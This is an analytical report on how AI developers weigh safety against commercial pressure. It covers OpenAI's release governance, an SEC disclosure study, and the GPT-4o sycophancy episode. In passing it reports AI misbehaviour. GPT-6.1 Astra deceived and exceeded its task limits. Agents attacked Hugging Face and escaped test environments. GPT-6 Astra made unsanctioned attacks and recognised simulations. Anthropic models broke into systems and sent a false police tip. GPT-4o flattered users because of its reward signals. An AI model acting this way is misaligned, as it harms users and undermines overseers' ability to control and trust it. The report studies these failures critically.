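OpenAI's figures on acute distress among ChatGPT users help illustrate how a common harm differs from a single catastrophe. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent (The Star, 2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time (Windows Central, *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*) and has since passed 1 billion (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*).

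| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| People per week, with 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| People per week, with 1 billion users and unchanged shares | 700,000 | 1.5 million |

The choice of unit affects how urgent a risk looks. OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal planning or intent. An engineer may treat "0.05% of messages" as a rare event, while "1.2 million people a week" sounds like an emergency.

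The table counts people who show signs of distress, and ChatGPT may not have harmed them. Many would be in distress without it, and some may get useful help from it. To compare the figures with a threshold based on deaths, one has to assume how often the chatbot makes things fatally worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bad answer contributes to a death in one in 100,000 of the weekly cases involving suicidal planning or intent:

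1,200,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12 deaths a week, or 624 a year.

That is more than 12 times the 50 deaths in the Frontier Governance Framework. But the framework's definition requires more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Here each person dies separately, after a different conversation, so each incident has one victim and the total could double without meeting the definition. A lawyer might argue that one faulty update sent to every user is a single incident, and the definition does not settle whether it is.

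The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm sets no time limit, so the hypothetical deaths would meet its threshold of "thousands" within a few years. They would probably still fail the fifth criterion, which requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, because the deaths accumulate slowly and the company can prevent later ones by changing the model.

### The case for a high threshold

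OpenAI argues that a high bar ensures the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers lesser harms. This approach makes practical sense because people notice common harms and complain, sue and talk to reporters, so a company can count cases and test whether a fix helps. A catastrophe may give no such warning, and a company that ranked dangers by complaints would not address the risk of bioweapons until someone had used one.

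A threshold must also separate some models from others. Almost any product with a billion users will contribute to some deaths in a year. If that were enough to cross the threshold, every model would cross it, and the company would have to stop releasing models or stop taking the threshold seriously.

Comparing expected harm can put either the rare catastrophe or the common harm first, depending on the odds of the catastrophe. If an attack that would kill a million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, more than the 624 in the example. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected toll is 100 and the common harm comes first. Nobody can estimate such odds to within a factor of ten, so this calculation cannot determine which risk should come first.

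The high threshold is defensible as long as something else forces action on harms below it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI also introduced safety tests for mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It built those tests from cases that its models handled badly and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying them by the number of users would not give a valid estimate of the harm.

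These measures are real, but the Preparedness Framework does not require them before a release, whereas it does require safeguards for a High or Critical capability. OpenAI could add a threshold for cumulative harm to its present ones, much as drug regulators consider how often a side effect occurs across all patients.

### What companies tell investors

Few outsiders see a company's internal risk rankings, but companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to identify which AI harms companies had warned about.

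Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

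For example, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But they listed no risk that matched another incident, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

| Type of risk disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and in the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
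| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| At neither point | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure varied greatly by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information, security flaws and unreliable performance, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and concentration of power. For dangerous reliance on AI, the category closest to the distress example, the rate was between these two. Tesla warned investors about misuse of its driver-assistance features, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not disclose the risks of their chatbots.

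A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the sorting, so the results depend on its accuracy. The researchers compared its labels with a human's on 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages. Two independent coders also checked 94 incidents that the study counted as disclosed both before and after. In 89 of them, the matching passage described the harm that occurred.

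Some companies may list every risk they can think of. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. If matches were random, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society, but they actually warned of 62% and 1%. Chance therefore does not explain why companies so rarely mention harms to society.

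The exact share of undisclosed incidents is less certain because it depends on how finely one divides the risks. It is 50% with 24 risk types, 42% with seven broad categories, and 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. A stricter test would find less disclosure, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Disclosure has also grown. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

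Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm enters the filings once somebody can make the company pay for it. A person whose privacy is violated can complain or sue, but there is no obvious claimant when a whole society becomes slightly less informed. If they are right, a regulator could get a company to give a harm higher priority by attaching a fine to it. The explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers saw only what companies disclosed and had no data on what each incident cost the company.

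Filings are an imperfect guide to a company's priorities for other reasons too. The study excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The incident databases also over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. At a company as big as Alphabet or Amazon, a serious harm to a few people may be too small to matter to investors. Filings also don't show how many engineers work on a problem, so how much Alphabet's lawyers write about a harm, if they mention it at all, may not reflect how much effort the company puts into addressing it.

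## Who inside the company can delay or stop a release?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision to release a model, or appoints someone else to make it. Safety staff can advise against a release but cannot block it. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can block it, at least formally. Other large developers also leave the decision mostly to senior executives, and they disclose less in their public documents about who could overrule those executives.

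### From test results to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines the High and Critical thresholds, also sets out how a model gets approved. Before a launch, staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well they work and an assessment of the remaining risk.

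The Safety Advisory Group then recommends the release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. It aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If a danger develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the group for an urgent review.

The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the advice and accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf. It can also decide without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who kept opposing launches could lose the seat within a year, although there is no public evidence of this happening.

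The group's advice may still influence decisions because OpenAI promises to document its reasoning, so an executive who overrules the group leaves a record that colleagues may see. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision and demand information about it, and the full board can reverse the decision or order a different course of action. A reversal can work even after launch if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

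OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. But it refers readers to the older document for details of who decides. It also assigns the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary to oversee risk under EU rules.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made commitments that strengthened the Safety and Security Committee.

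Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists 20 concessions in the two states' agreements. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on these matters. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. The Foundation also appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

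On this account, the committee has a veto. The scope of the veto is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. For example, the veto might or might not cover an update that makes a chatbot more likely to flatter people in distress. The Preparedness Framework predates the agreements and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

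In September 2026, the coalition assessed how well OpenAI was keeping its commitments. The table shows the ones that bear most directly on releases.

| Commitment | Coalition's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
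| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| The corporation gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most of the corporation's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many have business ties to OpenAI or its industry |
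| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | OpenAI had named nobody, but had until late October |
| The corporation publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined | The first report was not yet due |

The coalition rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 commitments and presumed compliant on eight. "Presumed compliant" generally means that the coalition saw no sign of a breach, often because the relevant facts are private. It found potential noncompliance on three commitments and partial compliance on one, called one uncertain and left two open. It found no definite breach.

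### Whether the Foundation uses its power

The best public evidence that the committee can slow a release comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

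This testimony shows that the committee takes part in real decisions before launch. But Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI accepted the committee's requests, so the testimony doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive strongly opposed one.

Not For Private Gain found early signs that the Foundation was exercising less oversight than the agreements were meant to provide. The committee is made up of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. When a lawyer in the Musk case asked about staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and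 said the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sit on the corporation's board. By the coalition's count, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that buy OpenAI's products. Such ties weaken the independence that the agreements were meant to secure, though they don't prove that a director would put revenue first.

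The coalition's complaint about staffing is stronger than its complaint about motives. A part-time committee without its own staff has to rely on information from the executives it oversees. But the Hugging Face attack doesn't show that directors improperly considered profit. Poor monitoring and a misjudged warning could produce the same result in a company whose directors cared only about the mission. Minutes of the board's discussions would be better evidence of the directors' motives.

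The power to halt releases may also do little about risks that arise during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI's incident responders, who had noticed suspicious activity in June, advised that it did not need to be stopped. The committee's remit includes safety processes during development, so it could have set stricter rules for tests. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

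California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, and OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as the one to which this applies. The coalition objects that this document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If executives bypassed the group, California would find it harder to prove a violation, although the document's reference to the older rules would give the state an argument.

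### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group depends on other staff, such as the Preparedness team, for its evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that responsibility for biological and cyber risks passed to senior staff within existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, described the change as streamlining.

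The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, but OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of the denial, and the OECD's account of the break-up follows the newspaper's report.

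In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing who works for those people and who combines their findings.

TNW argues that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold. But under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes that assessment and leadership makes the final decision. The reorganisation therefore did not remove a formal veto, though it may have changed the quality of the evidence.

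Safety specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner, and a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. But a specialist in a team with a launch deadline may find it harder to object, and nobody may see how several moderate risks combine. If the specialists all report to the head of safety, that would reduce both problems.

OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in early August, shortly after the reported break-up, so its process could evidently still produce a costly decision. This is weak evidence of how the new arrangement will work in a year, when the people who built the old one may have left.

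### How other developers divide the power

Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the officer's post, so this check comes from a senior insider. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect most of the board but has no vote on individual releases, so its influence is slower and less direct.

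Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their arrangements in less detail. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each one.

| Company and text | Advises | Decides on a release | Can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and restructuring agreements (October 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
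| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Internal safety teams and outside experts | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The policy gives nobody a separate veto; the board and Trust are informed first |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Safety researchers, who prepare the case for release | A corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not stated |
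| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not stated |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | "Risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks | Not stated | Not stated |

A company's board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive, even if the safety framework doesn't mention this. In practice, that depends on who controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors would struggle to stop a release he wanted. At Anthropic, the Trust's power to elect directors makes the board more independent of the company's executives.

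Naming a decision-maker also makes a decision easier to investigate. If an Anthropic model caused serious harm, a court or regulator would know which two people to ask about what they had seen before approving it. At Meta, it would first have to find out who was on the leadership team.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

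Jain said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed the limits of its task. These faults are worse together because a model that hides what it has done is harder to catch when it oversteps.

OpenAI gave up a valuable product, at least for a time, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The news came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). But OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while trying to correct the faults.

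An internal rule may partly explain the decision. The Preparedness Framework sets no pass mark for alignment tests, but it does call for evidence that a highly capable model won't cause severe harm on its own. OpenAI lists several arguments that could support such a case:

- the model can't carry out the harmful task without human direction
- it has sound values
- it reliably follows instructions
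- people and monitoring software would catch it in time
- it has no access to the systems it would need

Poor alignment results would badly weaken arguments that the model was safe because of its values or because it followed instructions. OpenAI could still have argued that monitoring or restricted access made the model safe enough to release. Since GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold for hacking, its successor would probably have needed a strong case for release. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a reason to take the results seriously, but somebody had to judge how bad they were.

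OpenAI may also have an unpublished pass mark, as the phrase "the bar" seems to imply. If so, it might have set the mark before the tests or after seeing the results. On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published early guidelines for the safety evidence it wants before continuing major training runs, and described them as a work in progress.

After weeks of growing outside pressure, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui links this caution to widely shared warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations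 more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model often appeared to identify the setting as a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real.

Commercial pressure mostly favoured a release, because customers wanted a better model and rivals could benefit from a delay. Jackson notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which gave OpenAI a reason not to announce another one. No regulator or court is known to have demanded that the company hold the model back.

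Most likely, safety staff judged the results unacceptable and leadership agreed, at a time when outside criticism had made a bad release more damaging to the company. Jain describes specific faults, and the decision immediately hurt the company commercially. But Jain speaks for the company, and OpenAI has not published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or said whether any executive wanted to go ahead with the release.

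It would help to compare the shelved model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier, on 3 September. If GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests with the same pass marks, the newer model's behaviour explains the different decision. If it would have failed, OpenAI must have raised its standard in September, possibly because of new evidence about the risk or outside pressure. Dated copies of the standard and the group's advice could help show which.

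Some outsiders may eventually see records of these decisions. In November, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access under the pilot appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord. To find out why a company held back a model, these assessors and auditors would need access to records of its decisions as well as its models.

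### Anthropic's delayed training run

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

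Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects such as alignment. Customers could keep using the current Claude models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

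Both descriptions could be right, because they refer to different effects. A company that waits six weeks can lose its lead over a rival, but the wait may delay dangerous AI by far less than six weeks if researchers keep improving their methods and other companies keep training models in the meantime. The forecast also depends on its assumptions, and it does not measure how much safer the delayed model will be. If better security prevented the theft of the weights, the six weeks could be far more valuable than the forecast implies.

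An existing public rule probably didn't force Anthropic to wait. In February 2026, when it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Because the company chose this new standard itself, its leaders' judgement is a better explanation for the wait. Amodei doesn't say in the quoted passage what part the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Trust played.

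Amodei also says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay, but this doesn't rule out pressure that had built up over several months. Since July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real systems and sent a false tip to the police, and Democrats in the House of Representatives had demanded answers from Anthropic and OpenAI about rogue agents. In September, Amodei had also publicly called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Going ahead at full speed in November would have exposed him to charges of hypocrisy.

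Internal documents from before the September essay would help separate these explanations. If Anthropic's security staff had already asked for more time, their judgement probably mattered most. If the idea first appeared after the criticism or the essay, reputation becomes a more plausible motive. Before the run begins, Anthropic could also publish the standard it set and the evidence that it has met it. If the company resumes training in January with the work unfinished, it will have based the restart on the date, whatever its reason for stopping.

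## What happens when a safety fix would cost users, revenue or time?

A company loses little by withdrawing a bad update within days, especially if its users dislike the update too. Other safety fixes make a popular product less appealing, take months of engineering or give a competitor time to catch up. OpenAI faced both kinds of fix in 2025, when versions of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when this misled or harmed them.

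The fullest outside account is a November 2025 New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, so several important details rest on three or four unnamed people. OpenAI's own published explanation agrees with the newspaper's on most of the sequence of events.

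### Warnings before the April update

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman passed the emails to several colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI therefore knew of the risk from March, at least in outline.

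OpenAI could not easily find out how many other users were having such conversations. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI had some earlier evidence about emotional dependence on chatbots. In 2020, its staff argued over whether Replika, an app for creating AI companions, should keep using OpenAI's technology, and the two companies eventually parted ways. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it gave OpenAI a reason to doubt that more use always meant a better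 product.

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said some colleagues found it controversial when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

### The decision to launch

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, showing each of these versions to different users. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, four employees told the Times.

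The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand. One member said HH felt off, was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a slightly different account. It says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and some worried about its tone and style. It also says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. If the testers named the problem, OpenAI's leaders overrode a specific warning, which is harder to do in good faith than dismissing a vague unease. Dated messages from the Slack channel could show which account is more accurate.

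The testers also had no sycophancy score to cite, because none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. Yet the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI could block a launch over failed safety tests, but those mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

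OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and happy users against a few experts' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

### How thumbs-up ratings produced flattery

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o in several steps:

1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, and train it further on examples of ideal answers.
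2. They give the model a prompt and have it write several answers.
3. Software scores each answer with a set of reward signals, which reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it.
4. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Repeating this process many times makes the model better at whatever the combined score rewards. OpenAI believes the ratings signal it added in April, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

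A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes a frank answer and a flattering one. Each answer's total score is (1 − w) × main signal + w × ratings signal, where w is the weight on users' ratings.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ratings signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if w = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
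| Total if w = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.375. Above that, each similar prompt in training makes the model more flattering, even if no engineer wants a flattering chatbot. Several small changes can together have the same effect, and OpenAI says that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

Ratings also record how a user feels at the time. Someone who loses their savings on the business plan a year later won't go back and change the thumbs-up. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one of 2 May, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025).

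The A/B test had a similar weakness. It compared versions by thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much people used the model. OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users, so a good result on these measures revealed little about sycophancy.

### A quick withdrawal and a slow repair

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

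OpenAI responded quickly to a fault that users hated, and it had an older version ready to use, a March update called GG. But GG was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI made GG the default again. According to the Times, it did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

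The table shows the time elapsed since 25 April, when OpenAI completed the release and complaints began. It gives a range where only the month of the first emails is public.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Time before pressure | March emails to 25 April | 25–55 days |
| Time to first measure | 25 April to the changed instructions on 27 April | 2 days |
| Time to lasting fix | 25 April to the release of GPT-5 on 7 August | 104 days |
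| Time to disclosure | March emails to the first explanation on 29 April | 29–59 days |

The fix may have taken longer than 104 days, because GPT-5 solved only part of the problem. It was less validating and pushed back against delusions. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did. An MIT laboratory also found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises. But the Stanford team said that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and the MIT team found that it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI says it has since made long conversations safer.

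Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, the chatbot told a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. The journalists don't describe a systematic search, so we can't tell from their count how common such crises are or whether they became more frequent after a particular update. Some of these people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT. In August, after the parents of the teenager Adam Raine filed a wrongful-death lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

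After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. Its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over poor alignment results is consistent with that promise.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to give paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

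OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as part of a product launch, without declaring it unsafe, so bringing the model back did not formally reverse a safety decision. But it gave subscribers back a model that was more likely to tell them what they wanted to hear. User pressure worked against safety in this case, although it had helped in April.

As a partial compromise, OpenAI was redirecting some sensitive conversations to safer models by October 2025, so subscribers could use GPT-4o for everyday chat and still get a more careful answer in a crisis.

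In the same month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. He said customers could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after the debate over Replika.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo with several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

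OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable for most products, but a person who returns because the chatbot feeds a delusion also counts as a daily active user. Return visits had also helped HH win its A/B test. A growth target doesn't prove that anyone weakened a safeguard. The Times reports only one of the memo's goals, so it is unclear whether others set limits on unhealthy use.

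OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so the retirement probably put less revenue at risk than the removal in August 2025 would have. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users had no access.

Some users were still asking Altman in October to bring GPT-4o back, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). One of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that people could run it themselves. This would spare OpenAI the cost of running an old model, but the company could no longer withdraw it or correct its behaviour.

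Software developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' programs to its models. That access will end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

Similar protests can arise over models that aren't unusually flattering. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes complaints about a later model, whose fans consider its replacement inferior. OpenAI now risks losing customers whenever it replaces a popular model, whether or not the new one is safer.

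### OpenAI's rival-release clause

A company that delays a model or has it refuse more requests can also lose customers to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework explicitly provides for another developer releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote when it announced the framework, "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI must announce any such change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

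Rivals may influence OpenAI's decisions even if it never invokes the clause. OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless release by another company raises that baseline, so safeguards that would have seemed inadequate before could seem sufficient in a routine review. OpenAI would not have to announce that as an adjustment. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards, either through the clause or through a routine review.

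Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

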